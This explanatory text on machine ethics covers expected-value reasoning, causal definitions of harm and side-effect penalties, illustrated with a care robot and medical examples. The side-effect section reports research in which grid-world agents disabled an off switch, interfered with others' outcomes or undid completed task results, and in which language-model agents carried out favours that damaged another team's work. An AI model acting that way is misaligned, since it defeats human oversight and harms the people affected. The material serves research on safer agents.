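# Predicting and Weighing the Consequences of a Machine's Actions

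## What must a machine work out before it can judge an action by its results?

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which an action is right or wrong because of its results. The best known is utilitarianism, which measures results in well-being and gives equal weight to everyone the action affects. For example, on the classic utilitarian account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on other people, and the fact that someone gave their word has no direct bearing.

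Philosophers worked these theories out for people and lawmakers. Over the past three decades, researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how machines ought to behave toward people, have tried to write them into software and robots. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, repeats an old remark that people face only one question, over and over, which is "What do I do now?" To answer it by looking at results, a machine needs four things that the moral theory doesn't supply ready-made: a list of the actions open to it, an account of what might follow from each, an estimate of how likely each result is, and some measure of how good or bad each result would be.

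### The calculation

An outcome is a way things could stand after the action, described in enough detail to be valued. Its probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is, and its utility is a number for how good or bad it is on some stated scale. The expected value of an action combines them:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the machine does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. The probabilities for any one action add up to 1. The machine works out the sum for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. Probability and value can be combined in other ways, but this is the usual starting point.

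Some consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends on what actually happens, and others that it depends on expected value, a distinction Hooker explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. A machine that has to choose now can use only the expected version, since the actual results don't exist yet.

Suppose a care robot is taking medicine to a patient and passes another patient who is unsteady on her feet. If it carries on, the medicine arrives on time, which is worth 4. If it stops to steady her, the medicine arrives late, which is worth 2. A fall counts −50. The chance of a fall is 0.1 if the robot carries on and 0.02 if it stops. (The numbers are invented.) Each action has two possible outcomes, a fall or no fall:

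- Carry on: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (4 − 50) = 3.6 − 4.6 = −1
- Stop: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × (2 − 50) = 1.96 − 0.96 = 1

So the robot should stop. A quicker way to see this is to compare only what stopping changes. Stopping delays the medicine, a loss of 2, but lowers the chance of a fall by 0.08, which avoids an expected loss of 0.08 × 50 = 4. The remaining 0.02 chance of a fall is there whatever the robot does, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

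The verdict is easily reversed. If the chance of a fall when the robot carries on is below 0.06, stopping reduces the risk by less than 0.04, which is worth less than the 2 lost through the delay. The verdict also changes if a fall is rated less bad than −25, or if three patients are waiting for the medicine, each with the same stake in its arriving on time, because the loss from the delay is then 6.

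| What changes | Carry on | Stop | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 1 | Stop |
| Chance of a fall when carrying on is 0.05 | 1.5 | 1 | Carry on |
| A fall counts −20 | 2 | 1.6 | Carry on |
| Three patients wait for the medicine | 7 | 5 | Carry on |

These are different kinds of mistake. Records of several hundred similar moments could settle whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.05, but observing patients can't settle whether a fall is worth −50 or −20. The corridor is the same in the first and third rows, which differ only in how bad someone judges a fall to be.

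### From Bentham's measures to a working program

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, listed seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity, purity and extent. Fecundity is the chance that a pleasure will lead to more pleasures, or a pain to more pains. Purity is the chance that the opposite kind of feeling will not follow.

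Bentham's list separates quantities that the formula also separates. Intensity and duration give the size of an effect, and certainty is its probability. Extent, the number of people affected, corresponds to what is now called scope, meaning whom the evaluation includes. Fecundity and purity are also probabilities, but of later effects, and Bentham noted that strictly speaking they belong to the act and not to the pleasure itself. Nearness is the exception. Bentham lists it separately from certainty, so a distant pleasure can count for less even when it is sure to come. Computer scientists get a similar effect with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces value for each further step into the future.

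Bentham also gave a procedure for judging an act. The person judging starts with someone the act affects most directly, values the pleasures and pains it produces at first and those that come after, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. They do the same for everyone else concerned, then add up the balances. Bentham didn't expect anyone to go through all this before every judgment, only to keep it in view. Later writers turned that concession into the view that a standard for which acts are right need not be a method for deciding what to do.

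Bentham's chapter gives no rule for the first step, which is to combine intensity, duration and certainty into one value. His own example suggests why this is difficult. He observes that the price of an estate in land depends on how long the buyer will hold it, how sure he is of getting it and how soon he will get it. The price does not include the intensity of the pleasures the land will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it.

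*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program from the mid-2000s that compared actions by the pleasure and displeasure they were likely to cause. The user entered an action and the name of a person it would affect, then chose one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure for that person, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and one of three levels of likelihood: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user repeated this for every person affected and every action. JEREMY multiplied each pleasure value by its likelihood, added up the products for each action and displayed the action with the highest total, or several if they tied. The fuller form of the algorithm also multiplies by duration, for instance in days, but the input screen left it out.

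The user supplied the actions, the people, the amounts and the odds, and the program did only the arithmetic. Anderson and colleagues argued only that a machine given the same data as a human being can follow the theory at least as well, and perhaps better, because a programmer can make it do the sums strictly, treat people impartially and go through all the possible actions. They called getting the data a problem for AI in general. This problem was one of their reasons for building programs that advise people before attempting machines that act alone, since an adviser can prompt its user for the missing information.

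JEREMY's coarse scales also matter. If a user enters the care robot's choice with the fall as a separate entry, they have to mark the fall "not very likely" under both actions, because 0.2 is the lowest likelihood available. The fall then contributes 0.2 × −2 = −0.4 to each total and cancels out. JEREMY therefore selects prompt delivery, because the inputs omit the difference in the risk of a fall, which was the only thing that made stopping the better choice.

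Like JEREMY, most of the 48 ethical machines reviewed in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) needed a person to prepare each case by hand. Only 27 percent processed their input automatically. The newest system in the review dates from 2018, so the figure describes an earlier generation of machines, but it shows that much of the early work on moral calculation left the hard part, preparing the case, to people. One proposal in the review, Cloos's Utilibot of 2005, would have gone further. This household robot was to estimate probabilities with Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables that record how likely each value is given the others, and then pick the action with the highest expected utility. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it as closer to a realistic thought experiment than to a finished machine.

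### Three difficulties

The same survey sorts the practical problems of consequentialist machines into three groups: identifying consequences, quantifying them and computing the answer in time.

Identifying consequences involves deciding how far into the future to follow effects and how many to group together as one outcome. The care robot has one outcome called "fall". Suppose that four falls in five cause a bruise, scored at −5, and the fifth causes a broken hip, scored at −230. The average is −50, and using that single figure does no harm as long as the mix of injuries is the same whatever the robot does. But a patient may well land more softly if the robot is holding her arm. If so, the mix of injuries depends on the robot's action, and the robot should have split "fall" into two outcomes. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that some outcomes would have happened anyway, and that a machine in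 a real situation often can't foresee all the possible consequences.

Quantifying consequences is hard because designers must first define utility. In trolley problems, where a runaway tram will kill either one person or several, the usual measure is the number of survivors. Outside such puzzles, people care about health, happiness and much else, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a different measure can give a different answer. Even if every consequence can be given a number, adding the numbers up may be wrong. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, likewise conclude from their review that designers need to define welfare before they can apply a principle. They also found that much research invokes "consequentialism" without specifying which kind.

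A machine can judge results without adding anything up. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) treats a state of the world as a set of statements that are true in it, and an action as something that makes some statements true and others false. Each agent has a minimum standard for each of its values, such as privacy or security, and a statement is acceptable if it meets all of them. The agent looks for actions that replace unacceptable statements with acceptable ones. This is satisficing consequentialism, in which a result has to be good enough but not necessarily the best available.

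A care robot built this way would not need to work out how many late doses are as bad as one broken hip. A patient on the floor would fail its safety standard, while late medicine might pass. But the model assumes that an action taken in a given state leads to exactly one next state, so it cannot represent an outcome with a 10 percent chance. The designers have made outcomes easier to value by assuming that the robot can already predict them perfectly.

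Everything above adds to the computation required. If ten uncertain yes-or-no facts affect the result, each action has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and with twenty there are more than a million. Designers therefore use approximations and rules of thumb, but Tolmeijer and colleagues note that someone then has to check whether the quicker answers are still correct.

### Rules need forecasts too

The main alternative is to judge an action by whether it fits a rule or duty, an approach philosophers call deontological. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman on the subway who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man. A consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, while a deontologist approves because there is a duty to help people in distress. The two approaches disagree in another of their cases, where John tries to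 deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth. Sally gets to work sooner, but a follower of Kant will still say that John acted wrongly.

Builders have more often chosen rules. The survey classifies fifteen systems as deontological, nine as consequentialist, and six as combinations of the two that put rules first. The distinction is not always clear. One of the nine, a household robot by Van Dang and colleagues, scores each possible response to a request by its utility under each of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and carries out the response with the highest total.

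A rule-based machine may still have to forecast the results of its actions. Some rules require little forecasting. To obey "do not lie", a machine only has to know what it believes and what it is about to say. But many of the rules that people most want machines to follow mention harm, which the machine has to predict. If the care robot has the rule "never leave a patient whose chance of falling is above 5 percent", it doesn't need to work out whether a fall counts −50 or −20, or how many patients are waiting, because whoever wrote the rule has settled those questions, but it still has to know whether the chance of a fall is 10 percent or 4 percent.

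The rule-based systems in the survey also depend on information about possible harm. Ethel, which oversees patients' medication, needs to be told how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to reach its maximum. ETHAN, a system for air traffic, ranks four principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. When the rules of the air conflict, it looks for the course of action that violates those principles least, so it needs some idea of what each course would harm or damage.

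The builders of JEREMY still needed forecasts after they gave up pure utilitarianism, which can permit killing one person to save five, for a theory with several duties that can override one another. One of their later programs, MedEthEx, advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It takes a score for each duty, and the score for avoiding harm runs from −2, if the action will likely cause severe harm that could have been prevented, to +2, if it will likely prevent severe harm. In one of the training cases that Anderson and colleagues describe, a patient with long-standing religious objections refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. They think the health worker should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully his own. His likely death doesn't decide the case,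 but someone has to forecast it before the program can weigh it against his autonomy.

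## Which effects count as results of the action?

To compare the care robot's two actions, a designer needs to know how likely a fall is if the robot stops and if it carries on. Estimating this from the ward's records could give the wrong answer, because staff tend to stop for patients who look unsteady, and those patients are more likely to fall with or without help. The records may therefore show more falls after someone helped than after someone walked past, even if helping prevents falls.

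### Seeing an action and making it happen

Suppose the records cover 2,000 encounters, half with unsteady patients and half with steady ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Patient | What staff did | Encounters | Falls | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady | Stopped | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Unsteady | Carried on | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Steady | Stopped | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Steady | Carried on | 800 | 16 | 2% |

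Stopping halves the risk for both groups. But overall, 82 of the 1,000 patients staff stopped for fell, compared with 56 of the 1,000 they passed. A machine that learned from these totals alone would estimate that stopping raises the chance of a fall from 5.6 to 8.2 percent. Unsteadiness is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the action and the outcome.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do". P(fall | stop) is the chance of a fall among the cases in which someone stopped. P(fall | do(stop)) is the chance of a fall if the robot stops for every patient, however steady. If unsteadiness is the only confounder, the do-probabilities come from weighting each group's rate by its share of all patients:

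- P(fall | do(stop)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 5.5%
- P(fall | do(carry on)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 11%

The expected value formula should use these probabilities. A randomized trial estimates them directly because a coin toss, rather than a person's unsteadiness, decides whom staff help.

A causal model makes the idea general. It consists of variables, an equation for each variable that sets its value from the values of its direct causes, and background factors that the model doesn't explain. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe the operation do(X = x) as replacing the equation for X with the fixed value x. In the ward, this removes the rule "stop if the patient looks unsteady" and leaves the equation for falls unchanged.

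The same model can also answer questions about a single past case. The robot walked past a patient and she fell. Would she have fallen if it had stopped? To answer this counterfactual question, the machine infers the background factors from what happened, changes the action, and recomputes the outcome. The probability that the action was necessary for the outcome is

PN = P(Y would be false if X were false | X and Y are both true)

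Nobody can directly measure the effect of steadying a patient, because no patient is both steadied and not steadied at the same moment. Estimating the effect requires assumptions about the equations as well as data.

### When the outcome would have come about anyway

The usual test of whether an action caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This "but-for" test fails when something else would have brought about the same outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and, a millisecond later, a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the test wrongly implies that the heart attack did not cause his death.

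They use a more permissive definition of cause, due to Halpern and Pearl. X = x, rather than x′, is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and o both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly none) such that, if they keep the values they actually had and X changes to x′, the outcome changes to o′.
3. X contains no superfluous parts.

With no variables held fixed, condition 2 is the but-for test. In the Batman example, the model includes a variable for whether the cannonball kills him. It didn't, because he was already dead. If we hold that variable at "no" and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack is a cause. This result depends on the model including that variable. Beckers and colleagues accept this, and argue that people can't have the debate properly until they state the causal structure.

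Suppose two robots each park a trolley against a fire door at the same time, and one trolley is enough to block it. Removing either trolley while the other stays in place would leave the door blocked, so under the definition neither action alone is a cause, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. If each robot chooses by expected value and takes the other's action as given, each can correctly calculate that its own trolley makes no difference, and the door stays blocked.

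*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues that a definition very close to the but-for test can work in situation calculus, a logic for describing actions and what they change, without the extra machinery.

### Equal results, different harm

Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover, but Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

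Their definition captures this preference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā, such as giving no treatment:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *a* is the action, *x* the context, *y* the actual outcome and *y\** ranges over the outcomes that the default action might have produced. The maximum ensures that only losses count. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To forecast harm, the machine averages *h* over the outcomes that might occur.

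In the example, patients have three independent traits. Half are robust and recover untreated, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are fatally allergic to treatment 2. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. These patients would also have died untreated, so the harm is 0. A patient on treatment 2 dies if she is allergic, which also has probability 0.2. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have lived untreated, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

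Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. The gain is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2, so a machine that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. To break the tie, they subtract a further penalty for harm, so that the machine maximizes U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the machine's aversion to it.

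This differs from ordinary caution. In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty. It prefers to change the stake or cancel because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once the harm penalty λ passes about 12. Below that, it multiplies the stake by 20.

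They also prove, under mild assumptions, that for any objective based only on actions and outcomes, some change in the environment makes the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the machine retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm.

Harm depends on facts that no trial reveals. Trials of treatment 2 would show that half of untreated patients and 80 percent of treated patients recover. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. The figure of 0.1 assumes that allergy and robustness are independent. Trials of treatment 1 would show the same rates, so judging it harmless also requires knowing how the drug works. The paper's most practical result comes from a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective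 one cut expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment effect by only 2 percent, but this also depends on the model's assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

### Harm as falling below a default

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility *d*, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than *d* and taking that action rather than some alternative is an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better one. For strict harm, it must also be true that the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

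The default utility, *d*, distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. Robin would be better off if Batman gave him a set of golf clubs, but he has no claim to them, so *d* is his utility without the clubs and Batman does not harm him by not giving them. A waiter in the United States can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him. In much of Europe, the same customer may harm nobody. These cases all have the same causal structure and differ only in the default.

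Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount. Where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) that of the alternative,

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The harm of the action is the largest such value over all the alternatives. If a tip of $20 is customary and utility is the tip divided by 100, then the default *d* is 0.2. A customer who has only $5 and leaves $1 causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The calculation uses 0.05 instead of 0.2 because she could not have left the customary tip.

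Their case of an autonomous car shows why the list of alternatives matters. The car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If the car could only steer or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the vehicle and the fence. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the dispute is about which actions were available, but it doesn't settle who is right.

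### Where the accounts disagree

For the two treatments, *Quantifying Harm* gives quite different figures. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default. Every death under treatment 2 then counts as harm, because the drug killed the patient before the disease could, so the harm is 20 percent. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die but would have survived under treatment 2, or 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent.

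| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is to give no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. A machine that only minimized harm would then leave patients untreated rather than give them treatment 2. By their own calculation, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46 percent of patients, which is the 50 percent who die minus the 4 percent whom neither drug could have saved. They also object that if the default is the treatment in the clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction would count as having done no harm.

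Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that using it doesn't imply moral approval. We usually judge whether a drug is harmful by comparing it with no drug, but we judge whether a negligent doctor did harm by comparing the care given with proper care. They find it odd to call treatment 1 harmful when it leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. Their machine still treats patients unless λ is large, because it subtracts harm from utility rather than minimizing harm alone.

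They also attack the broader notion of cause. In one of their cases, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and suppose that the officer swims out, the soldier survives. The same reasoning that correctly blamed Batman's heart attack therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. In another of their counterexamples, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and pays it all back. Bob ends at his default utility, so on the account of Beckers and colleagues Alice did no harm.

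Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along chosen causal paths, for instance by leaving out the path through Eve's pity. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose whichever paths give the desired answer. The criticism is fair, but a modeller can also adjust the default utility in Beckers and colleagues' definition. Either way, a person has to decide what the victim was entitled to expect before a machine can compute the harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition is also harder to compute, because the machine may have to search through many sets of variables to hold fixed.

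Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue against comparing actions by counterfactual harm. In their example with three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They prefer a definition based on expected utility, which cannot produce such a cycle. A cycle can also arise with three equally common types of patient whose outcomes under A, B and C are (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1), where higher is better. Two of the three types do worse on A than on B, two do worse on B than on C, and two do worse on C than on A. This cycle comes from counting the patients who do worse. If one adds up the sizes of their losses instead, the three treatments tie, since each has an average outcome of 2.

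It matters whether a machine tracks how many people it makes worse off or by how much. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to decisions made step by step. It defines a harm rate, the share of people who do worse under the chosen action, and a harm value, the expected loss. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to the agent's own internal model, so a machine with a mistaken model can cause harm that its model did not predict.

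### Measuring side effects without listing them

Every definition so far needs a utility for the person affected. If the designer of a delivery robot forgot that anyone cares about vases, the robot will see no harm in breaking one. Some researchers have therefore tried to penalize a machine for changing the world more than its task requires, without listing the changes to avoid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the machine's reward at each step:

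reward − β × d(s, b)

Here *s* is the state the machine has reached, *b* is a baseline state, *d* measures the distance between them, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. A robot should then walk around a vase, since the detour takes little extra effort, but still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss in the machine's ability to get to other states:

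d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max{0, R(b, g) − R(s, g)}

The sum runs over all N states *g*, and R(s, g) measures how easily the machine can get from *s* to *g*. It is 1 if the machine certainly can, 0 if it can't, and, in the discounted version, lower the longer it takes. A room with 50 places for the robot to stand and two vases, each intact or broken, has 200 possible states. A robot that has broken nothing can reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only 100, and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 50, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the baseline is still reachable, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so it would give a robot that had broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

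Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. They give the machine a set of auxiliary reward functions, and penalize actions that change how well it could pursue them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method, which in one natural form amounts to maximizing

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

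R is the reward for the task, a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type *i* that the machine could collect over time after taking action *a*. The auxiliary rewards needn't resemble anything that people value. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated ones made agents in small grid worlds cautious but still effective. The reasoning is that a machine that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often keep its ability to pursue the right one, which the designer failed to specify.

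The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode. When the baseline was doing nothing from the start, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But penalizing every change can also discourage improvements that people want.

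### A vase on a conveyor belt

Both methods compare the world with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can itself create incentives. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds. In one of these worlds, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will smash when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt.

The agent does well when the baseline is the starting state, because the vase was intact at the start. But suppose the belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry diner, and the agent only has to walk past. Once the diner eats the sushi, the starting state can't be reached again, and the agent is penalized. To avoid the penalty, it takes the dish off the belt, which is called interference. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline interfered consistently, whereas an agent with no penalty left the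 sushi alone most of the time.

Another option is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase smashes there. After the agent has rescued the vase and collected its reward, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step, so the agent puts it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Most versions of the penalty produced it, but the exceptions included versions that penalized only irreversible losses, since taking a vase off a belt can be undone.

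The last baseline is the world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it smashes, the baseline contains a smashed vase too. To catch such effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing more, then compare the two futures, giving less weight to later differences.

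| Baseline | Bad incentive |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Stop changes that others cause, such as a diner eating |
| Inaction from the start | Undo the good the task achieved, by putting the vase back |
| Inaction from the latest step | Cause damage that arrives later, unless the agent simulates the future |

With that correction and the latest-step baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility performed well in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. These results show that a good value of β exists for each world, but not that a designer could find it. Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each world by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which a designer using the method in practice would not have written down. They also gave the agent a perfect simulator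 of what happens when it does nothing. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which isn't feasible in a larger world.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. On a winding road, a driverless car that does nothing crashes. If the car's actions are compared with doing nothing, spilling a passenger's coffee adds nothing to the penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Inaction is a poor standard of comparison where people depend on a machine to act, as with the hospital that treats nobody. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that such a default is hard to define for all tasks.

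### From grid worlds to software agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight λ while the system runs. It makes these adjustments using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping error rates within a set limit. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

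*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring the actions of AI agents, relies on an explicit list. A contract names the external things that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action has side effects if taking it instead of a no-op changes the probability distribution of what happens to any of these, and the agent can't undo the change quickly and cheaply by itself. Sending an email or making a payment can qualify, but the agent's internal reasoning does not. This definition is much easier to apply than relative reachability, but it misses anything the contract leaves out.

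*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. That paper instead studies how to train small models on examples of what not to do. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel an agent gives up to avoid a side effect, killing animals, during a task that never mentions them. The result can differ from the same model's answers when someone asks it about animals.

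*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do favours for other teams. Some of the favours are traps that can damage an absent team's work. The penalty cut the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. Agents also granted fewer favours, down from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success of the teams asking for help fell by the same amount, so some of the added safety came from helping less. The experimenters also gave agents automatic reports of errors that their earlier changes had caused. One version listed all the files edited in the last round, and another used a counterfactual test to find the exact code that broke something. The results suggest that these reports can help agents keep granting favours but carry them out more safely.

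## How many beings, and how much of the future, must be considered?

The care robot's calculation covered two patients over a few minutes. Its designer could also have counted the nurse who has to lift a patient after a fall, or followed the effects of a broken hip for months. Someone has to choose whose interests to count, how finely to distinguish between them, and how far ahead to look.

Leaving someone out of the sum of a plan's consequences gives their interests a weight of zero. If the sum excludes nurses, an injury to a nurse's back doesn't count against the plan. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, point to the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a psychological measure of how far people extend moral concern to outsiders, animals, ecosystems and future generations. Adults differ markedly on this, so a designer can't simply adopt the common view.

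A robot can count every patient and still choose badly if it merges groups that face different risks. In the ward records, stopping cut the risk of a fall from 20 to 10 percent for unsteady patients and from 2 to 1 percent for steady ones. If a fall counts as −50 and the delay as −2, stopping gains 5 − 2 = 3 for an unsteady patient and loses 1.5 for a steady one. Half the patients are unsteady, so a robot that uses the average risk for everyone calculates that stopping gains 0.75 per patient, and it always stops. A robot that distinguishes the two groups stops only for unsteady patients and gains an average of 1.5 per patient, twice as much.

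A machine's horizon is how far ahead it considers the effects of its actions, measured in steps or time. If a robot always steadies patients, they may walk less on their own and grow weaker over a month. A robot that looks only five minutes ahead will never take that weakening into account.

### Counting later effects for less

A designer can give effects gradually less weight the further away they are, instead of ignoring all effects past a fixed point. With a discount factor γ, an effect *t* steps away keeps γᵗ of its weight.

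| Discount factor | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, an effect's weight falls to 37 percent after 100 steps, which is less than two minutes if a step is a second and more than three months if a step is a day.

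Uncertainty is one reason to discount. If there is a 1 percent chance each day that a patient leaves the ward and the robot's influence on her ends, the chance that it still affects her after 100 days is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. This probability belongs with the others in the expected value formula. A designer who includes it there and also discounts by 0.99 per day counts the uncertainty twice and gives the effect only 13 percent of its weight.

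If welfare itself is discounted, as Bentham's measure of nearness allows, a pain counts for less simply because it comes later. At 1 percent a year, one death today outweighs 150 deaths 500 years from now. The philosopher Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and attributed it to a weak imagination. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage with approval.

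The main argument for discounting is that without it, a benefit of 1 at every step forever has an infinite total. The smallest permanent gain would then justify any finite sacrifice today, and a machine couldn't use totals to rank two permanent gains. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the same benefit is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100. But a small yearly chance that humanity dies out also makes the expected total finite, and it doesn't imply that later people matter less. Weighing the future this way may still demand a great deal of people alive now. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, a permanent benefit of 1 a year is worth about 1,000.

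Both reasons for discounting can produce the same γ in a program, but a designer should revise the two discounts differently. If the robot learns that a patient will stay for six months, the discount for her possible departure should disappear, while a discount on welfare itself would remain.

### More detail, shorter horizon

*Bounded Morality* describes a trade-off between how much detail a machine considers and how far ahead it looks, since both use the same limited computing resources. Kanwal and colleagues represent a moral situation as a graph. Each node is a party whose condition matters morally, and an edge joins two parties if one can directly affect the other. At each step, a party's condition depends on its own and its neighbours' previous conditions and on the machine's action. Welfare at any moment is a sum of terms for the nodes and the edges, so relationships can count as well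 as individuals. The true value of a plan is the discounted sum of welfare over all future steps.

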